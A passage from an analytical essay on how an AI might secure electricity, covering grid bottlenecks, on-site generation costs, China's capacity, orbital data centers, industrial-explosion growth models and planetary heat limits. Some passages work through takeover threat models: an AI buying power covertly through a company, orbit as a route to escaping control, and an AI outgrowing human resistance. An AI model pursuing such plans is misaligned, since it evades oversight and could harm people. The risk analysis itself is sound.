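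*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2028 more than half of each year's new US data center capacity will rely on on-site power, because the grid can't add capacity fast enough. The grid still serves most US data centers today, and many companies combine grid and on-site power. CSIS describes a 2 GW Meta data center in Louisiana with two gas plants of its own and contracts for 1.5 GW of solar. ExxonMobil, by contrast, has announced 1.5 GW of gas plants with no grid connection.

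### Solar farms, reactors and the grid itself

Solar panels have no comparable queue, because factories, most of them Chinese, can make more than the world installs. Crews can usually build a large solar farm in one to two years. The United States installed a record 30 GW of solar in 2024, according to CSIS. Supplying a constant gigawatt takes 5 to 6 GW of panels in a very sunny place, so that year's panels could have supported five or six one-gigawatt data centers. Each would need roughly 110 square kilometers of panels. ITIF (2025) notes that good sites are usually far from users, so a solar farm often needs a new power line too.

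Nuclear reactors take much longer. Builders began the two new Vogtle reactors in 2013 and finished them in 2023 and 2024. Building a reactor in China typically takes five to six years. Restarting closed reactors is quicker, but few are in good enough condition. The three candidates for restart that CSIS lists would supply about 2.2 GW, and improvements to working reactors could add another 3 GW. CSIS doesn't expect small reactors of new designs to contribute much before the mid-2030s.

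A long power line takes perhaps two to four years to build after approval, and its substations need large transformers. Factories make each one to order, winding the copper coils partly by hand, then drying the insulation and testing the finished unit. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, up from around 50 weeks in 2021. The work of making one hadn't changed much, so most of the added time came from the queue. Equipment orders at GE Vernova's grid business stood at $41 billion in July, nearly three times the revenue the company expects from that business this year. Since taking full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec, GE Vernova has been able to fill US orders from factories in other countries.

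| Equipment | Wait for delivery | Construction on site | Recent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 3 to 5 years | 1 year or more | 35 GW a year from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy |
| Reciprocating engines | 1 to 2 years | Months | Several GW a year worldwide |
| Fuel cells | Months | Weeks to months | 2 GW a year planned at Bloom |
| Solar with batteries | Months | 1 to 2 years | 30 GW of US solar in 2024 |
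| Large reactors | Included in construction | 5 to 6 years in China, 10 to 11 at Vogtle | No new US reactors since 2024 |
| High-voltage lines | 2 to 3 years for transformers | 2 to 4 years | A few hundred miles a year in the US |

Buyers can do some of these steps at once, such as clearing land while they wait for a turbine. A developer starting from nothing could therefore have fuel cells or solar panels running within one or two years, while a large gas plant would take about four to six.

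### What a gigawatt costs

AI companies accept expensive electricity because chips cost much more. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs $876 million. The 530,000 GB200 chips the site could run would rent for about $18.6 billion a year at $4 an hour each.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly electricity bill for 1 GW | Share of the chips' rent |
|---|---|---|
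| 10 cents | $0.9 billion | 5% |
| 20 cents | $1.8 billion | 9% |
| 30 cents | $2.6 billion | 14% |

If power from on-site generators costs 30 cents a kilowatt-hour and grid power costs 10, the owner pays an extra $1.75 billion a year. The owner earns that much from the chips in 34 days, so opening two months earlier would more than cover a full year of the extra cost.

A gas plant would also recover its construction cost if it let a one-gigawatt site open three months sooner, even if the owner scrapped the plant once the grid connection was ready. Utility Dive gives a price of about $2,500 per kilowatt for US gas plant orders in October 2025. At that price, a plant with 30% to 70% spare capacity would cost $3.3 to $4.3 billion, equal to nine to twelve weeks' rent for the site's chips.

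Valuing chips by their rent overstates their worth to an owner, because rent includes the cloud company's profit and the calculation assumes that customers use every chip all the time. The purchase price gives a more cautious comparison. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion for 170 MW of IT power. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, or $7.5 billion a year over five years. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a gigawatt of IT power plus cooling would cost $1.1 to $1.2 billion a year, about 15% of that annual cost. A company might hesitate to pay three times as much for electricity, but it would hardly leave the chips idle to avoid the expense.

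An AI working through a company could therefore pay a great deal for fast power without arousing suspicion, since its competitors do the same.

### Is electricity the main bottleneck?

CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing. It says the big cloud companies couldn't get enough power in early 2025 for the chips they already had, and that the national grid had effectively no spare capacity. The country added 172 GW of power plants between 2010 and 2024, but much of that was wind and solar, which may produce little when demand is highest. PJM's planners count only 13% of a solar farm's capacity toward meeting peak demand, compared with 78% for gas, 84% for coal and 95% for nuclear. By that measure, the 30 GW of solar installed in 2024 counts as about 4 GW. CSIS concludes that each new gigawatt of data centers needs a matching gigawatt of dependable supply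 in the same region.

Epoch AI's December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The cost figures above strongly support this. Companies that can afford double or triple the usual price for electricity have many options that an ordinary factory doesn't, including rented generators, fuel cells and oversized solar farms.

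Much of the disagreement is about a small number of hours each year, because a grid built for the hottest afternoon has plenty of unused capacity most of the time. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025) estimates that the US grid has 76 to 126 GW of spare capacity for users that can pause for a few hours at a time when the grid is under strain. The range comes from a Duke University study. The lower figure assumes that new users give up 0.25% of their electricity over a year, and the higher figure assumes 1%. For the one-gigawatt site, losing 1% of its running time would cost $186 million in rent, much less than a new gas plant. The capacity estimate leaves out bottlenecks on local lines, so new users could not connect 100 GW wherever they liked.

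Old coal plants could also run for more hours. The United States had 188 GW of coal plants at the end of 2024, and CSIS reports that the coal fleet produced 42% of its maximum output in 2023, down from 61% in 2014. Running today's plants at the 2014 rate would add an average of 36 GW without new construction, enough for more than half of the world's AI chips. Most of the plants are over 40 years old, so the extra wear would cause more breakdowns, and the added electricity would mostly come outside peak hours. Still, an AI that needed power quickly could get a large amount this way without waiting for new turbines.

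AI's worldwide power capacity rose by at least half in 2026, so electricity didn't stop the buildout, but it did get harder to buy. Turbine makers were quoting delivery dates after 2028 when CSIS published its paper, and GE Vernova is now signing agreements for 2031. Texas halted data center approvals. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion construction program, had only 0.3 GW running in April 2026, 15 months after its announcement, with six more sites under construction. Epoch AI projects that it will pass 9 GW by 2029.

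Idle chips would be the clearest sign of a power shortage. At the end of 2025, about a fifth of the AI compute that companies had bought wasn't running. Some of those chips were surely in transit or waiting for a building, so a lack of electricity can explain only part of the idle compute. Companies may also order fewer chips when they know they can't power them, which would hide part of the shortage. But Li and Bye treat memory production as the limit on the number of chips in their forecast, which would make little sense if manufacturers had chips they couldn't sell.

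The evidence so far favors Epoch's position on the total amount of computing, but CSIS is right that power often determines where a site is built and when it opens. The easy ways to get power may run out as demand grows. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that US AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and Epoch AI itself warned that AI supercomputers might run into power constraints by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That warning concerned individual giant sites, which are much harder to supply than the same number of chips spread across many places.

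### China has the power but not the chips

The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI centers in 2025 and wrote that people there treated the availability of energy "as a given" and a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). China's National Energy Administration reported about 315 GW of new solar and 119 GW of new wind that year. With coal and other plants, the country's total capacity rose by about 540 GW, ten times the 53 GW that the United States added, according to the EIA.

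These figures exaggerate the gain in usable electricity, because solar and wind run well below full capacity most of the time. Consumption is a better guide, and China used about 500 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, an average increase of 57 GW. In one year, with existing technology and human workers, it added about as much supply as all the world's AI chips can draw today. Building tens of gigawatts a year is therefore well within what present industry can do, and the slower pace in the United States comes mainly from how it organizes and pays for construction. But China built up its factories and trained its crews over decades, and no other country could copy that quickly.

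Yet China has much less AI computing. In early November, Epoch AI compared Huawei's Horinger site, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with Colossus 2 in the United States. Horinger had about 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its computing capacity, so its chips provided less than half as much computing per watt. Construction at Horinger isn't unusually fast either, since its buildings take about two years from the start of the shell to full operation.

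The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use in 2026. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which makes its total output roughly 200 times higher. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but its advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's output.

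Epoch AI reports that the software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would need around 5 GW, including cooling and other equipment, which is about as much as China's electricity use grows in a month.

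### Spreading training over many sites

A company that can't get several gigawatts at one site can try to split the work among several sites. This is easy for inference. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that inference, training and experiments each used about a third of AI's power.

Training one large model across distant sites is harder, because in ordinary training the chips exchange updates to the model after every step, and over long distances they would sit idle much of the time. One solution is to train a separate copy at each site and combine the results periodically. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed with small models that one such method, DiLoCo, could perform about as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

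*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Epoch AI has also worked out how to split a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Each site would need about 830 MW, less than Colossus 2 already has. Epoch thinks companies will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first, since a single site is simpler to run.

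Companies already split training runs across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in more than one data center, and Microsoft has linked its large AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so they can work on the same job. Volunteers and small companies have trained much smaller models on chips scattered across several continents. Splitting a training run lets the builder use spare capacity on several grids instead of waiting for one very large connection, though it doesn't reduce the electricity the run takes.

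### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting chips on solar-powered satellites. In a suitable orbit, a satellite is in sunlight almost all the time, so it needs few batteries, and it avoids opposition from neighbors. In November 2025, the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

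Generating a gigawatt in orbit would take very large structures. Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so panels that convert 30% of it would have to cover about 2.5 square kilometers. The satellites would also have to radiate their heat into space, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A flat radiator at 27°C gives off at most about 920 watts per square meter from its two sides combined, so radiating a gigawatt of heat would take more than a square kilometer of radiators.

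If all the equipment weighed only 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the equipment for a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes, as much as 24 International Space Stations. Launching it would take 100 flights of a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, the launches would cost $15 billion, as much as a gigawatt of electricity for 17 years at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. At $200 per kilogram, a price Google thinks rockets might reach in the mid-2030s, they would cost $2 billion, as much as a little over two years of that electricity.

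Orbit also has drawbacks for an AI trying to escape human control. People couldn't cut a satellite's power by opening a breaker, but they could jam its radio links or refuse to launch replacements. A failed chip would stay broken unless the AI had robots there to repair it. Any government with a tracking radar could locate the satellites.

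## How fast automated industry could build its own power supply

Waits for turbines and transformers are long because too few factories and trained workers make them. If machines could do all the physical work of industry, including making more machines, the workforce could grow along with the factories. Each new factory could help build the next, so production would grow exponentially. Very fast growth of this kind is called an industrial explosion. It could eventually give an AI far more electricity than the world generates today. How soon this could happen depends on how long it would take to build an automated economy and how fast that economy could then double.

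### Growth rates from input-output tables

The most detailed estimates come from Binder, who used the US government's input-output tables. These record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminum. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points. But that economy was much like the one in his tables, while Binder applies the method to one that doesn't exist yet.

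Binder assumes that robots and computers replace every worker and, at first, that industry uses all its output to expand. He then looks for the mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate without any running short of supplies. John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest such rate.

Suppose an economy's only product is machines, and each year $100 of machines can make $70 of new ones after paying for supplies, while $10 of the original machines wear out. The stock can then grow 60% a year. If it grows continuously, it doubles every (ln 2)/0.6 years, or about 14 months. In general, a growth rate of λ a year gives a doubling time of about 0.69/λ years.

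The first post in Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates the rate for factories that run around the clock, then adds obstacles one at a time.

| Obstacles included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labor | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels take twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
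| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots make little difference because they would be cheap compared with people. A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work day and night would pay for itself in six weeks.

A later post, also part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, using only methods industry has used before. Some of the gain comes from leaving out offices and other things only human workers need. More comes from cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy would grow a billionfold before the machine wore out. Old production methods also help. A steel mill in 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery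 for each ton of steel, which is an advantage when cheap robots can do the work.

### Two rougher estimates

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note they describe as rough, reaches a similar figure by simpler methods. One method uses the value US manufacturers produced in 2022, which was about 48% of the value of their physical capital. This suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think factories running day and night under skilled AI management could do it in a year or less.

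The other method estimates how long a robot would have to work to pay for another robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a growing robot population also needs new factories, which take a year or two to build, so the estimate rises to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human designers and managers lowers the estimate to about one year.

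Both methods use today's prices to measure how hard things are to make, and those prices could change a lot in an economy without wages. The result has some historical support. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years. Doubling every year would be faster than any of these, though not vastly faster.

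Davidson and Hadshar also think AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace human workers. They expect more productive workers to double output, better-run companies to triple it, and office workers who move to manual jobs to double it again. Multiplying these factors probably overstates the gain, because better management is one reason some workers are more productive. A turbine factory with twice as many workers would also need more machine tools to double its output.

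As factories gained experience, robots would get cheaper and growth would speed up. Davidson and Hadshar think robots might eventually double in number every few days or weeks. They base this on biology, where fruit flies in good conditions can double in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but automated industry would also have to build its own power plants.

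### Starting from today's economy

No country could switch to maximum growth immediately. The US economy produces a lot of consumer goods and services but relatively little machinery. Machinery's share of output would have to rise to 16 times its present level. In the second post of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this transition for 71 industries while keeping human consumption at or above today's level.

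| Scenario | Time until utilities double | Time until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Factories keep their present hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Factories run around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Around the clock, with half-year delays and half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |

In Binder's model, electricity production doubles in about four years and again in another two, while machinery and metals double within months. Electricity takes longest because the industry is already large, which leaves less spare equipment elsewhere to redirect to it, and because power plants need a lot of equipment relative to their output. The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has the machine tools and steel mills it lacked at the start.

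Doubling US electricity in four years would add about 125 GW a year on average, roughly twice what China added in 2025 with human workers. The forecast therefore depends much more on its assumptions about robots than on the early rate of construction, which isn't extraordinary. The four years begin only when robots can do every industrial job and investors are building as many as they can. The model then reaches 20 million robots in about four years and hundreds of millions by the eighth year. That is about twice as fast as Lee expects after the first good prototype.

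### How much energy slows growth

Energy industries take unusually long to duplicate themselves. In an automated economy, the steel industry could produce the steel needed to duplicate itself in about 19 days, while a power industry built from solar farms would need 19 months to generate the electricity needed to duplicate itself.

With present energy sources, and without the equipment that only human workers need, the whole economy can grow at a rate of at most 1.15 a year, doubling every seven months. If electricity from solar farms replaces fossil fuels, the maximum rate falls to 0.48 and doubling takes 17 months. But completely free energy would raise the 1.15 rate only to about 1.5, because shortages of machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

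The need for electricity at night could slow growth further. In his first post, Binder calculated a growth rate of 0.45 for an economy that ran on solar farms with four hours of battery storage. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

### The energy payback limit

A power system can't reproduce faster than it can generate the energy needed to build another one. The energy payback time, *T*, is how long a power source must run to produce the energy used to build it. Suppose all the power plants in an economy have an output of *P* watts, and each new watt of capacity takes *T* watt-days of energy to build. If all of the output goes into construction, capacity grows at the rate:

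d*P*/d*t* = *P*/*T*

This is exponential growth at a rate of 1/*T*. Using any of the energy for something else slows it down, so in general:

λ ≤ 1/*T*, and doubling time ≥ *T* ln 2

A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day produces as much energy as went into making it in ten days. An economy that ran on such panels couldn't double its power supply in less than 6.9 days. Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, so their minimum doubling time is a little over eight months.

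The formula holds for any builder, however intelligent, but a better design can shorten *T*. Most of the material in a present-day solar panel protects it through 25 years of weather. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year has plenty of time to generate the energy needed to build many more.

### A solar farm designed to copy itself

One proposed solar design replaces glass panels with a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square meter. Machines unroll the film across the ground and staple it down. It contains two thin layers of perovskite, a kind of crystal that absorbs light very well, and should turn about 25% of the sunlight into electricity. Iron-air batteries, which release energy as iron rusts and store it by reversing the process, supply power at night. Aluminum lines carry the electricity 1,000 kilometers.

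All of this takes about 0.9 megajoules of energy for each watt of average supply. A watt is one joule per second, so the system generates that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. If factories took no energy to build, the system could double in 7.2 days.

Factories take energy to build too. Building a large pot for smelting aluminum takes about 2.6 terajoules. Making aluminum in it takes about 62 terajoules a year, so production uses as much energy in 16 days as construction did. In today's economy a pot runs for years, so the energy used to build it hardly matters. In an economy growing at a rate of λ, the average machine has been running for only 1/λ, so faster growth raises the construction energy per ton of aluminum.

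Each step in making the system therefore has two numbers: its direct contribution to the payback time, and the breakeven time of its machines, which is 16 days for the aluminum pot. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every step gives a total, *B*, that measures how much the factories slow growth. If *T*₀ is the payback time with free factories, the full payback time is:

*T* = *T*₀ + *B*λ

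Growth is fastest when λ*T* = 1, which gives:

*B*λ² + *T*₀λ = 1

For this design, *T*₀ is 10.4 days and *B* is 154 days², so:

λ = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) = 0.054 per day

The doubling time is (ln 2)/0.054, or about 13 days. It rises to 16 days when the time needed to process materials and build factories is included, because the system has to use energy on these steps well before the new panels produce any.

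| Design | *T*₀ | *B* | Doubling time | With supply lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local use, no storage | 1.7 days | 77 days² | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Local use, with storage | 4.3 days | 66 days² | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km lines, with storage | 10.4 days | 154 days² | 13 days | 16 days |
| 1,000 km lines, no storage | 12.3 days | 443 days² | 19 days | 23 days |

Over long distances, batteries save more energy than they require. A power line without storage has to carry the midday solar peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much metal as carrying the same energy steadily.

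These doubling times apply only if the AI's chips use none of the electricity. Any power used for computing would slow the growth of the supply. If half the power went to computing, the right-hand side of the equation would be 0.5 instead of 1, and the 13-day doubling time would become 21 days.

Nobody has built this system, and several of its parts have no close equivalent in use today.

| Assumption | Present evidence |
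|---|---|
| Robots can do all the mining, manufacturing and installation | No robots can do this yet |
| Factories can mass-produce efficient perovskite film | Small laboratory cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency |
| Equipment only has to last one year | Solar farms are usually meant to last 25 years |
| The battery's catalyst lasts a year | Tests have lasted only hundreds of hours |
| Robots can build most factories in two to three weeks | Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 days, which was very fast |
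| Factories can be lighter than today's | An AI model estimated their size and build time |

The size of the factories affects the result less than one might expect. With factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time before counting lags rises from 13 days to 32. But the system couldn't reproduce itself at all without capable robots. The 16-day figure is best read as a sign that energy alone wouldn't prevent very fast growth, not as a forecast of how fast an actual economy would grow.

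### From 30 gigawatts to 3 terawatts

Suppose an AI expands its power supply from 30 GW, enough for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, to 3,000 GW (3 terawatts, or TW), a little less than the world's average electricity generation today. This hundredfold increase takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings.

| Doubling time | From 30 GW to 3 TW | With five years to build the first self-reproducing industry | From 30 MW to 3 TW |
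|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 27 years | 32 years | 66 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 12 years | 17 years |
| 16 days | 3.5 months | 5.3 years | 9 months |

Automated industry can start doubling on its own only once it can reproduce every part of itself. Until then, its growth depends on human workers and existing factories, however quickly a solar panel generates the energy used to make it. The five years in the table are only an illustration. If self-sufficient AI takes 50 years, Lee's median forecast, cutting the doubling time from one year to 16 days would shorten the whole process by only about a ninth.

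The starting size also matters. An industry that already uses 30 GW would be enormous, so the last column starts from a thousandth of that, or 30 MW. The smaller start adds ten years if the industry doubles every year, but only about five months if it doubles every 16 days.

An expansion on this scale would be impossible to hide. Allowing for losses in batteries and power lines, 3 TW would take about 110,000 square kilometers of solar film, an area the size of Virginia. In the fastest case, half of that would appear in the last 16 days. Because the film lasts only a year, robots would have to replace about 300 square kilometers of it every day to keep the supply steady. If people destroyed the factories that make the film, most of the electricity would be gone within a year.

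### Start-up and chips

The estimates show how fast an automated economy could grow, but they don't show that anyone will build one. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder about the estimates, commented that they show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

Binder accepts that companies may take years to adopt the technology, but thinks this would only delay the explosion. He considers a few years negligible when nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for forecasting the long-run economy, but a few more years could determine whether people notice a hostile AI in time to stop it.

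Chip production may be harder to expand than power generation. One commenter on Binder's first post thought it plausible that the most advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because their factories are extremely complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could build far more chip factories than usual and start them early, but he admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail. The commenter still thought chips might become the bottleneck after several doublings.

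Binder's reply depends on how much computing a robot or an artificial office worker needs. He assumes one server with eight processors can replace more than a hundred human workers. His table shows that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, though he has written that such an increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. He accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing needs could be a strong drag on growth, though he expects it to be temporary.

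Robots might manage with older kinds of chip that are easier to make. But a harmful AI would still need advanced chips to run more copies of itself on the extra terawatts.

### Complex machinery and missing skills

The payback calculation counts the energy used in mines, smelters and simple factories. Robots, trucks and chips have longer supply chains and need more precise manufacturing, so they could easily take longer to multiply than the solar farms. Input-output tables include these industries but average many products together, so a table can show how much machinery the electronics industry uses without showing that one rare machine delays the rest of production.

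The economists Jones and Tonetti study the more general problem of weak links, tasks that hold back production because machines can't do them or do them slowly. They estimated that the US private business sector would have lost about 87% of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, even with machines improving at their historical rate. Better machines helped mainly when businesses could use them for more tasks.

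Binder answers that a few unautomated tasks would matter less than people think, because workers displaced from other jobs could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, before it ran out of workers. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. The hundredfold increase from 30 GW to 3 TW takes 6.6 doublings, so it would be possible only if AI had learned those tasks.

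The reply works for an economy in which people cooperate. An AI that had killed or driven away its workers couldn't rely on them for even one task in 20, and a single missing skill, such as replacing a bearing in a chip-making machine, might eventually stop everything. Binder's argument therefore applies better to a company that automates its factories than to an AI trying to survive alone.

The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if machines did no research. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's result, because full automation would remove every weak link, including the few most important ones that partial automation might leave.

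### Demand and human resistance

Another commenter asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubled every month, since people want only so many cars. If companies sold everything to consumers, weak demand could well slow growth. Others replied that countries in an arms race can use unlimited industrial output, and that an AI expanding for its own purposes wouldn't need customers. Binder also expects competing countries and companies to reinvest most of what they produce, because those that didn't would soon fall behind.

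People might instead forbid the expansion or attack the automated industry. This would be easiest at the start, when the industry was small and bought many parts from human suppliers. Binder points out that when production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output. With a 16-day doubling time, people who waited two months to respond would face an industry that had grown about 13-fold. But if friendly governments had automated industries of their own, a hostile AI might never get such a lead.

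Forethought warns that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many ways of doing so involve controlling new physical infrastructure. The best time to restrict an AI's access to self-reproducing factories would be before the factories worked well, but that is when the threat would be hardest to prove.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concluded that most were unlikely to be decisive and that explosive growth was plausible, but that high confidence wasn't justified. Binder's work has since answered part of the concern about bottlenecks, at least for energy and basic materials, but has done much less to settle how strongly people would resist such growth.

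### Minerals, land and carbon dioxide

An automated economy that kept doubling would eventually run into the limits of the planet. Mineral supplies wouldn't stop it from expanding to 3 TW. At 100 TW, the fast solar design would need 9 million tonnes of iodine, while known reserves are about 6 million. It would also need more cesium than known reserves hold. Factories could extract iodine from seawater or use a different kind of panel. At 1,000 TW, or one petawatt (PW), the system would need 884 million tonnes of copper, about 90% of known reserves, and twice the known reserves of tin. These totals would be even higher if robots didn't recycle the worn-out film each year.

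Land becomes a serious problem at about the same scale. The film delivers about 40 watts per square meter on average in a sunny place, so 1 PW would take at least 25 million square kilometers, which is 17% of the Earth's land and nearly three times the area of the Sahara. Battery and transmission losses would raise the share to about a quarter of all land.

Fossil fuels wouldn't need so much land, but cheap oil would run out after a few doublings. Binder estimates that building four times today's stock of factories, buildings and machines would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it releases about a kilogram of carbon dioxide for every kilowatt-hour of electricity. Running 3 TW of coal plants for a year would release about 26 billion tonnes, roughly 70% of the world's current annual emissions from fossil fuels. At 1 PW, coal plants would release 26 billion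 tonnes every 26 hours.

### Waste heat

Nuclear power produces very little carbon dioxide, but it still heats the planet, because its electricity turns into heat that is new to the Earth's surface. The Earth has an area of about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square meters, so 1 PW of nuclear electricity, averaged over the whole planet, would add:

10¹⁵ W ÷ (5.1 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 2 W/m²

Today's reactors release about three units of heat for every unit of electricity, so generating 1 PW with them would release 5.9 W/m² of heat. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 W/m² and would eventually warm the Earth by around 3°C. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, the 1 PW of nuclear generation would warm the Earth by about 4.5°C. Fusion plants would have the same problem. But at 3 TW, nuclear plants would add less than 0.02 W/m², so waste heat wouldn't limit a hundredfold expansion of AI's present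 power supply.

Solar panels add little heat to the Earth if they are about as dark as the ground they cover. The sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, and the panels turn some of it into electricity, which becomes heat somewhere else. But if desert sand reflects 35% of the sunlight and panels reflect 10%, each square meter of panel absorbs about 50 extra watts, slightly more than the electricity it delivers. Generating 1 PW with dark panels on bright deserts could therefore add about 1 PW of heat to the Earth. Using darker land would avoid this extra heating, but that land has more people, crops and forests.

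Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how soon waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable. For energy use that grows at a constant rate *r*, the time to reach a limit is:

*t* = *k*/*r*

Here *k* is the natural logarithm of how many times energy use can grow before it reaches the limit. If the limit is the heat that would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C, *k* is about 10, so energy use could grow by a factor of around 22,000. At 15% growth a year, it would reach that limit in 67 years.

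The 15% comes from the recent growth of data centers' electricity use, which was 1.5% of the world's total in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all human energy use. If only data centers grew that fast, reaching boiling would take about 40 years longer. But boiling is far too high a limit, since people and crops would die long before that. The same formula gives the time until energy use rises from today's 20 TW to 1 PW, at which point its heat would reach 2 W/m² if none of the energy came from the sun.

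| Growth rate of all energy use | Time to 1 PW | Time to reach 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 130 years | 333 years |
| 15% a year | 26 years | 67 years |
| 115% a year, the maximum with present energy sources | 3.4 years | 8.7 years |

The last row is unrealistic as a forecast because oil shortages and carbon dioxide would cause trouble first, but it shows how quickly sustained growth can use up a margin that looks enormous today. Raising the limit tenfold would add only two years to the times in that row.

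### Growth that harms people

Such growth could kill people even if the AI didn't want anyone dead. It might expand its power supply for some other goal and ignore the farms, rivers and climate that people depend on. People could then lose their food and shelter without a virus or a war. A government or company in full control of its machines could do similar damage if it cared only about staying ahead of its rivals.

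Automated industry could start harming people well before it reached the planetary limits. Automated mines and factories would compete with people for water, metals and land, and their owners could outbid almost anyone. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors would buy up machinery and construction work. Poorer people might go without electricity or building materials while total production was rising faster than ever.

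Fast growth would also leave little time to react. If an AI could find enough materials and kept doubling its solar farms every 16 days, in about two months they would grow from 1% of the Earth's land to 16%, more than the roughly 11% that cropland covers.
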